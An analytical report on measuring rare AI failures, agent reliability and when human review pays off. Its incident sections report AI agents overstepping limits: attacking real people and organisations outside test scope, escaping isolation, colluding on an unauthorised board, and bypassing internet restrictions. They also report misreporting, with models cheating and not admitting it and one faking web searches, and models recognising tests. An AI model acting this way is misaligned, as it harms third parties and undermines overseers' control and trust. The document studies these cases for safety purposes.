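Running three million trials for every kind of failure would take a lot of computation, so researchers look for methods that need fewer. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of a model with activation steering, sample from it, and correct for the change in probabilities. If a bad answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to reach similar estimates.

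The estimation method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have and outsiders often don't. Testing only one wording of a request can reveal little about the risk of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

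Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They start with what they call the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no answer in the test is bad, some queries come closer than others. The researchers take the ten highest elicitation probabilities, see how quickly they rise towards the top, and extend the trend to a larger number of queries. They expect this to be a straight line:

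$$-\log(-\log Q(n)) = a' + b' \log n$$

$Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, and $a'$ and $b'$ are constants fitted to the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 reaches a probability of one in a million and one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

| Queries | Probability for the worst query |
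|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The first two rows come from the test, and the others are extrapolated. Jones and colleagues use such a curve to forecast the probability for the worst query, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

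Tests of the method used Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries.

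Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to test more, but it can show that a rate is below a strict limit only if the forecast is far below that limit. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source.

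*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer, one might find the longest tenth of the answers, search among similar prompts for the longest tenth again, and repeat. Three steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. Outsiders can use the method because it needs only prompts and answers. It worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

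These researchers used greedy decoding, so their probabilities reflect the random choice of prompt, not random sampling of the answer. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure instead of real users, and the estimates changed substantially with a different procedure. The researchers therefore say the figures are for comparing models and don't show how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

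For agents, a common measure is whether a run completes its task. An average success rate hides how reliable the agent is on any one task. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$, then the chance of succeeding in all of $k$ runs (pass^k) and the chance of succeeding in at least one (pass@k) are the averages over all tasks of

$$p_i^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-p_i)^k$$

Two imaginary agents show the difference:

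| Agent | Average success | At least once in five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves each task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

A user of the first agent can learn which tasks to give it. A user of the second has to check every result.

Real agents succeed or fail consistently on some tasks and vary between runs on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 attempted 32 programming scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. But its overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent using a Claude Sonnet model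 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

An agent can fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. In one group of tasks, 11 of the agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent got 11% of the tasks right on all three. The failures in this group tended to recur from one attempt to the next, so running the agent again is unlikely to fix them.

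*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that runs can agree in outcome but differ in their steps or cost. The steps matter most for control. For example, two runs may both book the right flight, but one may also read the user's private letters.

Differences between agents are also hard to measure. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that a developer needs about nine repeated runs to detect an improvement of two percentage points and about 36 to detect an improvement of one point, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

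Repeating a test a few times reveals very little about rare harm. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, five harmless runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Small risks also add up over long runs. If each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing damage, a run of 200 actions has about a 2% chance of doing damage.

### What breaks the inference from test to use

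The rule of three assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the conditions in which people will use the model. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts and samples 3,000 answers to each. The resulting three million trials aren't independent. If one prompt in 10,000 always leads to a harmful answer, the test has a 90% chance of including no such prompt. The developer would then see no failures and claim a rate below one in a million, when the true rate is 100 in a million.

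Developers can estimate how often a new model will produce bad outputs by testing it with real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes information that identifies users, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts bad replies of 20 kinds, such as sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. After the release, OpenAI counts bad replies again in real conversations and compares the results.

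The forecasts for three GPT-5 models were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of the change right in 84% of cases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

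The researchers think that forecast was wrong mainly because the test software differed from the software that served users. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were better for the behaviours whose rates changed most. OpenAI was studying its own products, but it fixed the main forecasts before looking at the results and reported the ones that failed.

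Even a realistic test can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of one million. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%.

Users also change what they ask, and some search for prompts that make the model fail. The failure rate on ordinary requests doesn't show how often these users will succeed. A developer can also have testers attack the model, but this measures the failure rate only for the attacks they thought of. When someone publishes a better attack, the failure rate rises quickly even though the model hasn't changed.

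If a developer updates the model or its system instructions, trials in which the old version produced no bad outputs do not, strictly speaking, set an upper limit on how often the new version will produce them. Even small changes may matter. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical bad behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though updated system instructions may explain part of this.

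Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests, and mislabelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The model also mentioned being tested, unprompted, in 1.2% to 26.8% of its reasoning during alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. With the simulated conversations, all these rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

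A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily notice one unprompted or behave better because of it. But if it does both, running more trials won't show how often it fails in real use. Three million answers without a failure would then put an upper bound on the failure rate only in tests.

After release, the developer can count failures in real conversations instead of in tests. A service that answers a million requests a day produces three million outputs in three days. But this method works only if the developer hosts the model and can recognise the failures. The failures will also have reached users before the developer counts them.

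## How often recent models have acted outside their instructions

In 2026, several AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Many did so during cybersecurity tests, in which an evaluator gives an agent a simulated network to break into. These cases are evidence about whether a developer can control what an agent does in a single run, how often its runs go wrong, and whether it runs at all. A developer may have one of these kinds of control without the others.

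### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents look for a protected piece of data on simulated networks. It ran this challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the intended scope and were directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, in July, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

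Ten in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%. That range is already wide, and it assumes that every run had the same chance of going wrong. In fact, the models differed greatly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for its own model, Claude Mythos 5, and the rest follows from AISI's totals:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Rough 95% interval |
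|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 14% |

AISI could have expected about 26 bad runs if it had used Mythos 5 for all 122, and three or four if it had used GPT-5.6 Sol. The pooled figure therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model. The five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

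The tasks differed as well. AISI was comparing an old simulated network with a new one, and in some runs it misconfigured the prompt, which made the challenge wrongly appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. This may have encouraged agents to look outside that scope, but it doesn't explain every case, because some went out of scope even when they had all the instructions they needed.

It is also unclear how many of the 19 actions broke a written rule. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol, points out that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but contained no explicit instructions on how the agents could use the open internet. AISI had given them internet access to download tools. The figure of 10 in 122 counts departures from what AISI intended, only part of which it had written down.

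Smaller departures are much more common. A week before the incident, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to reach its goal through an action that was out of scope or against the rules. The models did not reliably admit this when asked.

### What happened when researchers replayed the attack

A single run shows only one of the things a sampled model might have done, so Anthropic learned more by restarting the record of an attack from a particular point. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

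About one in six replays from this point contained no attack, so the preceding text had made an attack likely but not certain. The rate depended much more on which model continued the text. Developers made those models, so this is evidence that their decisions can change how often an agent attacks, even though they can't determine what it does in a particular run. The 83% attack rate doesn't describe a typical run, because the replays started from a record that had ended in an attack. Only nine of Mythos 5's 43 full runs contained any unsanctioned action.

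In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation to see whether the model would respond to a good reason to stop. They gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether an attack would do harm. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express.

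Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition implies that the rate should have fallen. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Fischer and Ravizza would say that it recognised this reason not to attack but did not react to it.

The targets in these experiments were simulated, and the model's reasoning often described them that way, which could be a defence of its behaviour. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that it gave invalid justifications for this conclusion, and it had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. The researchers found similar but less pronounced behaviour in other companies' models. They recommend treating such attacks as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

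### Two models that change places

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation before OpenAI released the model, and published the results in September. It counted how often an agent completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

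The precision of these percentages depends on the number of runs. Both figures fit 48 runs per model, since 14 of 48 is 29.2% and 3 of 48 is 6.3%. If AISI did run each model 48 times, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. Astra would then clearly be worse than Sol on this test, but Sol might be no worse than GPT-5.5, because a model with a true rate of about 6% could still have 48 clean runs, as GPT-5.5 did.

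AISI also tried stricter instructions, which limited the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval. In some of these cases, it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI's tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI ran them on simulated tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour and Sol received 73. It also cites another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

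| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: more serious flags in simulated Codex tasks | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

All three results can be correct. AISI's percentages are for completed attacks, so they depend on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. If Sol started attacks in 60% of runs and succeeded in 10% of those, it would complete attacks in 6% of runs. If Astra started attacks in only 35% of runs but succeeded in 83% of those, it would complete attacks in 29% of runs.

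Astra is more skilled than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Breaking in was the assigned task, so the test measured the models' ability rather than whether they follow instructions.

But skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also carried out other unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than Sol. OpenAI seems to have reduced misbehaviour in the situations it tested but not in those AISI tested. A developer can't assume that an agent that misbehaves less often on one set of tasks will also do so on another.

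### Why these rates don't describe ordinary use

AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking, because it wanted to see what the model itself would do. It had done the same in July. To get from a rate measured this way to a rate in ordinary use, one needs at least two more numbers:

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{agent attacks}) \times P(\text{safeguards miss it})$$

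As in the filter formula, the later probabilities are conditional. AISI designed its test to supply an opportunity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that Astra proposed the out-of-scope attack after AISI had given it a summary of earlier failed attempts. The classifiers were off, so they did not reduce the last factor below 1. The 29.2% therefore estimates only the middle factor, in one unusual situation.

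Suppose, using invented numbers, that one ordinary run in 10,000 offers a comparable opportunity and that the safeguards miss one attack in 100. If the agent were as likely to attack as in AISI's test, about one run in 3.4 million would end in an attack that the safeguards miss. The rate would be a hundred times higher if the safeguards never worked.

The middle factor may also differ outside the test. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may act more boldly than it would on a real network, or it may behave better because it suspects someone is watching. The measured rate is therefore neither an estimate of the rate in ordinary use nor an upper limit on it. It does show how much a developer is relying on its filters. Isolation and monitoring may also be needed, but AISI warns that they could become less reliable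 as models improve.

### When agents influence one another

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI published its findings in August, on the same day as an independent investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

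It would be a mistake to treat this as 1,200 trials with 700 failures. An agent that reads another agent's message continues from a different text, so its probabilities change. Even if the software draws each agent's tokens independently, the runs then depend on one another. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between any two runs, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always turn out the same way. The number of independent runs that would give equally precise information is

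$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nobody knows what ρ was in this case, but even a small value makes a large difference:

| Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval around 700 in 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 56% to 61% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 48% to 68% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30% to 82% |

To measure the correlation, a developer would have to repeat the whole test with many separate groups of agents, because a single group, however large, provides only one observation.

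Correlation between agents also affects how many fail at once. Suppose a developer reduces the failure rate to 1% and runs 1,200 agents at a time. If the agents are independent, about 12 fail in each run. If they all do the same thing, none fail in about 99 runs out of 100, and all 1,200 fail in the remaining one. The average is the same, but a security team that can deal with 12 stray agents may be unable to handle 1,200.

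AISI's July runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. The ten bad runs are therefore weaker evidence about the rate than ten independent ones would be. The rule of three applies to an evaluator's tests only if the evaluator prevents agents from reaching anything an earlier run could have changed.

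### Breaches that began with a faulty test environment

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and it found a fourth after searching further in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

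An agent in this position can break into a real company while doing what its instructions appear to ask. A more careful agent might have noticed that the systems were real and stopped. But a correct network setting would have prevented the breach whatever the model sampled, so the people who built and ran the test had a form of output-level control and failed to use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from the one at AISI, which had deliberately connected its agents to the internet.

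Three incidents in 141,006 runs would be about one in 47,000. However, this rate is weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it has access to real systems. Many of those runs may not have had such access, and without it an agent can't breach anything outside the test. The initial search also missed a set of runs that did have access.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring only if the reviewer rarely misses a breach, and a reviewer that misses up to about half of all breaches could still have caught all four. A Claude reviewer may also overlook the same things that the Claude model under review overlooked while acting.

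Faulty test environments seem hard to avoid. In AISI's December test, a mistake in the simulated network's router gave the agents a better starting position than intended.

### What developers could still stop

The developers could still stop these models from running. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. While preparing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had also introduced isolated testing environments and limited the network access and tools available to its more capable models. Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

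In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it then also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had tools. (The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents during the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites.)

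OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a newspaper report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision is evidence that OpenAI had full control over whether the public could use the model, but had not made out-of-scope behaviour rare enough to release it. If OpenAI had published the weights before running the tests, it could not have controlled public use either.

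A pause can't undo what an agent has already done, and a developer won't order one for a problem it hasn't noticed. Noticing often took a long time:

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |
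| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's runs | 25–28 July | 28 July |

The Medicare portal belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. For weeks nobody knew about this, so OpenAI could have switched the agent off but had no reason to. Under Chin and colleagues' account of control, OpenAI lacked the observation step of the feedback loop.

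AISI was the quickest to notice. Its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system and ended every run within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system to monitor the evaluation in real time. It is now introducing one that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately. In January, one of Anthropic's models breached a real system and nobody noticed for seven months, though the company's systems may have improved since then.

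## Whether a degree of control can say when a human must review

A developer that can't make harmful outputs rare enough can have people check outputs before they take effect. Checking all of them would be slow and expensive. A measurement of how well the developer controls the system would help if it could determine which outputs a person has to see.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that laws and standards confuse "oversight" with "control". They define control as practical measures that prevent failures before or during use, such as a limit programmed into the software or a person who must approve each action. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy. It is meant to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to prevent the next one. A bank exercises oversight when it reverses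 a fraudulent payment the following day. Testing a model before release by attacking it is also oversight, but it prevents harm only if somebody then uses a control to fix the problems found.

Under these definitions, reading a chatbot's answer before the customer gets it is control, while reading last week's answers is oversight. The distinction depends partly on what counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory whose inspector rejects faulty products. One can say that the inspector oversees the production line, or that the line and the inspector together form a system that controls what leaves the factory.

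For a sampled model, an inspector of this kind supplies some of the control over outputs that the developer lacks, because the inspector can stop an answer that nobody chose. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements that give the reviewer different amounts of influence, using the example of a route planner. In "trivial monitoring", the driver can only accept or reject the route. In an "endpoint action", the driver picks one of several routes. In an "involved interaction", the program and the driver exchange questions and answers until they have a plan. With a language model, the reviewer might similarly approve or block one draft, choose among five, or keep asking for changes. Chiodo and colleagues prefer the third arrangement because it gives the person the most influence, though it also makes the process less predictable. Most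 companies that speak of human review probably mean that someone can approve or block an output, so the calculations below assume that.

### Whether to run the system and whether to review an output

Somebody has to decide whether the system may operate at all and, for each output, whether a person must review it first. A figure for the degree of control may be good enough for one of these decisions but useless for the other.

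Suppose two models each write 100,000 answers a day, of which 100 are harmful. Both have a failure rate of 0.1%. Ninety of Model D's harmful answers are among 1,000 that the software can pick out, perhaps because they mention medication. Model E's harmful answers look like all the others. The company can afford to review 1,000 answers a day, and its reviewers catch 80% of the harmful ones they see:

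| Harmful answers per day | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| In total | 100 | 100 |
| Among the 1,000 reviewed | 90 | 1 |
| Caught | 72 | 0.8 |
| Reaching users | 28 | 99.2 |

To decide which answers to review, the company needs to know how risky a particular answer is, which the failure rate doesn't measure. A reviewer can see an answer only after the model has sampled it, and by then it is either harmful or not. Its "risk" is therefore the share of answers with the same visible features that turn out to be harmful.

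Whether to run a model also depends on what review will achieve. A company might reasonably run Model D, with 28 harmful answers a day reaching users, and refuse to run Model E.

Four scales could serve as a degree of control:

| Scale | What it measures | What a review decision still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | How often outputs or runs break a stated requirement | The risk of this particular output |
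| α | The share of openings from which a result may be out of reach | Whether anyone wants the result, and how bad it would be |
| Calibration | How closely outputs match requests | Which mismatches do harm |
| Scored meaningful human control | How well people can understand, predict, stop and check the system | Agreement on how much each of these counts |

These scales can give conflicting results. A model that writes in any style a user asks for has a low α and good calibration for style, but it may still give dangerous answers to anyone who asks for them. There is also no way to convert one scale into another, so nobody knows how much better calibration would have to be to make up for a doubled failure rate.

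### A score for meaningful human control

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a way of putting meaningful human control into numbers. They designed it for cyber weapons that states operate, but they think an auditor could use it for a commercial system that recommends posts to users. The auditor scores five dimensions from 0 to 1:

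| Dimension | Weight | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | Nobody documented the system's behaviour before use | Documents describe its behaviour in all conditions of use |
| Prediction | 0.25 | The operator can't tell what it will target | The operator can list all possible targets beforehand |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | An operator can abort at any time |
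| Time to intervene | 0.10 | Actions are irreversible as soon as anyone can see them | There are hours or more to react |
| Audit | 0.10 | No record of the actions survives | An outside body can review a full record |

The total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. To comply, a system has to reach

$$M^* = (1-w_O)\,\pi + w_O\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)$$

Here $w_O$ is the weight of override, $\pi$ is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and $R$ is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. When $R$ is 15, the threshold is 0.875 if $\pi$ is 0.85 and 0.98 if the targets are entirely civilian.

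Nayak and colleagues scored eleven known state operations between 0.19 and 0.66. The only system to pass the lower threshold was a hypothetical, carefully governed defensive program, which scored 0.91. They then had three separate copies of a language model apply the scoring guide. Their scores were close to one another, but they put the hypothetical program at 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold. The researchers accept that it remains open whether any real system could pass.

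They also looked for published evidence on how much each dimension should count and found none that matched their list. They gave override the largest weight because the EU's AI Act and the International Committee of the Red Cross both stress the ability to stop a system, but described the exact weights as illustrative. The bar has a similar weakness, because it sets the score a system needs for audit equal to the probability that a target is civilian, and it is hard to see why the two should be equal.

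The prediction score would be a particular problem for sampled models because it would count unpredictable wording as a lack of control. Nayak and colleagues give a recommender system a low score for prediction because nobody can list in advance which items a given user will see. A chatbot would score low for the same reason, even if its developer knew that it gave a harmful answer only once in ten million requests.

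### Two systems that swap places when the weights change

An insurer's letter writer drafts letters that wait several hours before they go out, so staff can stop any of them. But nobody understands why it sometimes gets things wrong. A payment agent does a simple job that its developer has tested thoroughly, but its payments go through within seconds. Their scores might be:

| Dimension | Letter writer | Payment agent | Original weights | Other weights |
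|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Prediction | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Override | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Time to intervene | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Audit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The payment agent scores higher than the letter writer with the original weights, 0.67 to 0.615, but lower with the weights that put more emphasis on being able to stop a mistake, 0.55 to 0.725. Both sets are reasonable, so the totals can't show which system people control better.

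A minimum level for each dimension would avoid part of this problem. If every score must be at least 0.5, both systems fail, whatever the weights. Nayak and colleagues recommend such a check alongside the total, because a system with perfect scores on the other four dimensions and only 0.6 for override would get 0.88 and pass the lower threshold. Minimum levels also show what to fix, which a total of 0.6 does not. The letter writer needs more testing, and the payment agent needs a delay before each payment.

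However, someone still has to choose the minimum. With a minimum of 0.3, the letter writer passes and the payment agent fails, and with 0.2 both pass. A minimum is easier to defend than a weight if it refers to a fact, for example that an operator can stop a payment within a minute of seeing it. But a minimum doesn't rank the systems that pass. One system ranks above another under all weights only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on some.

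### When review is worth its cost

None of these totals takes account of what it costs to have a person look at an output, or of how likely that person is to notice a problem. A simple rule does. Let $p$ be the chance that an output is harmful, $L$ the loss if it takes effect, $d$ the chance that a reviewer catches it, and $c$ the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is $pL$. With review, the company pays $c$ and still suffers the harm that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is $c + p(1-d)L$. Review is cheaper when

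$$c + p(1-d)L < pL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \times L \times d > c$$

If a harmful output costs $10,000, a reviewer catches 80% of them and each review costs $2, the threshold is 2/(10,000 × 0.8), or 0.00025. The company should then review any output with more than a one-in-4,000 chance of being harmful. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the threshold rises to 0.001, or one in 1,000:

| Loss from a harmful output | Threshold if d = 0.8 | Threshold if d = 0.2 |
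|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| $10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.00001 |

A degree of control can give at most one of the four numbers, the probability $p$. Two models with the same failure rate may need very different amounts of review if one recommends films and the other recommends drug doses.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose a cruder rule with three levels of risk. AI may make low-risk decisions alone, while a person must supervise moderate-risk decisions and make high-risk ones. The rule is easier to apply, but it mostly sorts tasks by their stakes and ignores how often the system fails. The categories can also mislead. Liu and Xu give data input as an example of low risk, but entering the wrong allergy in a patient's record could kill the patient.

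The formula leaves out reviewers' own mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless outputs and each mistake costs $100, every review costs about $1 more, and the threshold rises from 0.00025 to about 0.000375. If the reviewer sees the output only after it has taken effect, $d$ has to include the chance that the damage can still be reversed, as it may be when an agent deletes a file but not when it emails a customer.

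Some outputs are also too hard for a reviewer to judge. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that changes the code of a complex program. A reviewer watching the model often can't tell what a change will do, because even the program's developers may not know. Automated tests might catch a fault that the reviewer would almost certainly miss.

### Reviewers who stop looking

The change in $d$ from 0.8 to 0.2 reflects how bad people are at watching for rare events. At the threshold of one in 4,000, a reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day would find one harmful output every 20 working days on average. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens.

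Later studies of pilots, drivers and industrial plant operators found that people trust a machine that is nearly always right and gradually stop checking it. This tendency, called automation complacency, is as common in experts as in novices, and practice doesn't cure it. It is worse when people have other work to do at the same time. People notice more of a machine's failures when it is less reliable.

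Improving a model can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching harmful outputs. Suppose a developer reduces the share of harmful outputs from 0.2% to 0.05%, and the reviewers' detection rate falls from 80% to 20% because harmful outputs are now so rare. In a million outputs, the old model produced 2,000 harmful ones, of which the reviewers missed 400. The new model produces 500, but the reviewers still miss 400, so the same number reach users.

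Complacency is only one reason reviewers fail. A machine may also work too fast for anyone to follow, or process more information than a person can take in. People who only watch a machine gradually lose the skill they would need to correct it. A doctor who has approved a model's letters for five years may no longer write them well.

Research on people and machines suggests three ways to avoid relying on a bored human monitor in high-stakes work. One is to wait until the machine is clearly better than a human expert, when complacency does little harm. Another is to use a machine that is obviously imperfect, so that people stay alert, but this makes sense only if the machine can do something people can't, such as find patterns in millions of records. The most promising is to give the machine the parts of the task it does almost perfectly and leave people real work to do on the rest.

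New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents, planned a division of this kind in 2018. It received about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. Its software would approve claims that were simple enough or that a statistical model rated likely enough to be accepted, and would pass the rest to staff. Because the software couldn't reject claims, only a human decision could deny an injured person money, and staff wouldn't have to read through a long series of obviously valid claims.

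Employers can also plant faults to keep reviewers alert. If one output in 100 contains a planted fault, a reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day will see about two planted faults a day. Employers can also use them to measure $d$. If a reviewer catches 80 out of 100 planted faults, $d$ is probably between 71% and 87%, at least for faults no harder to see than the planted ones. Some evidence also suggests that people rely less blindly on a machine when they are held accountable for their accuracy.

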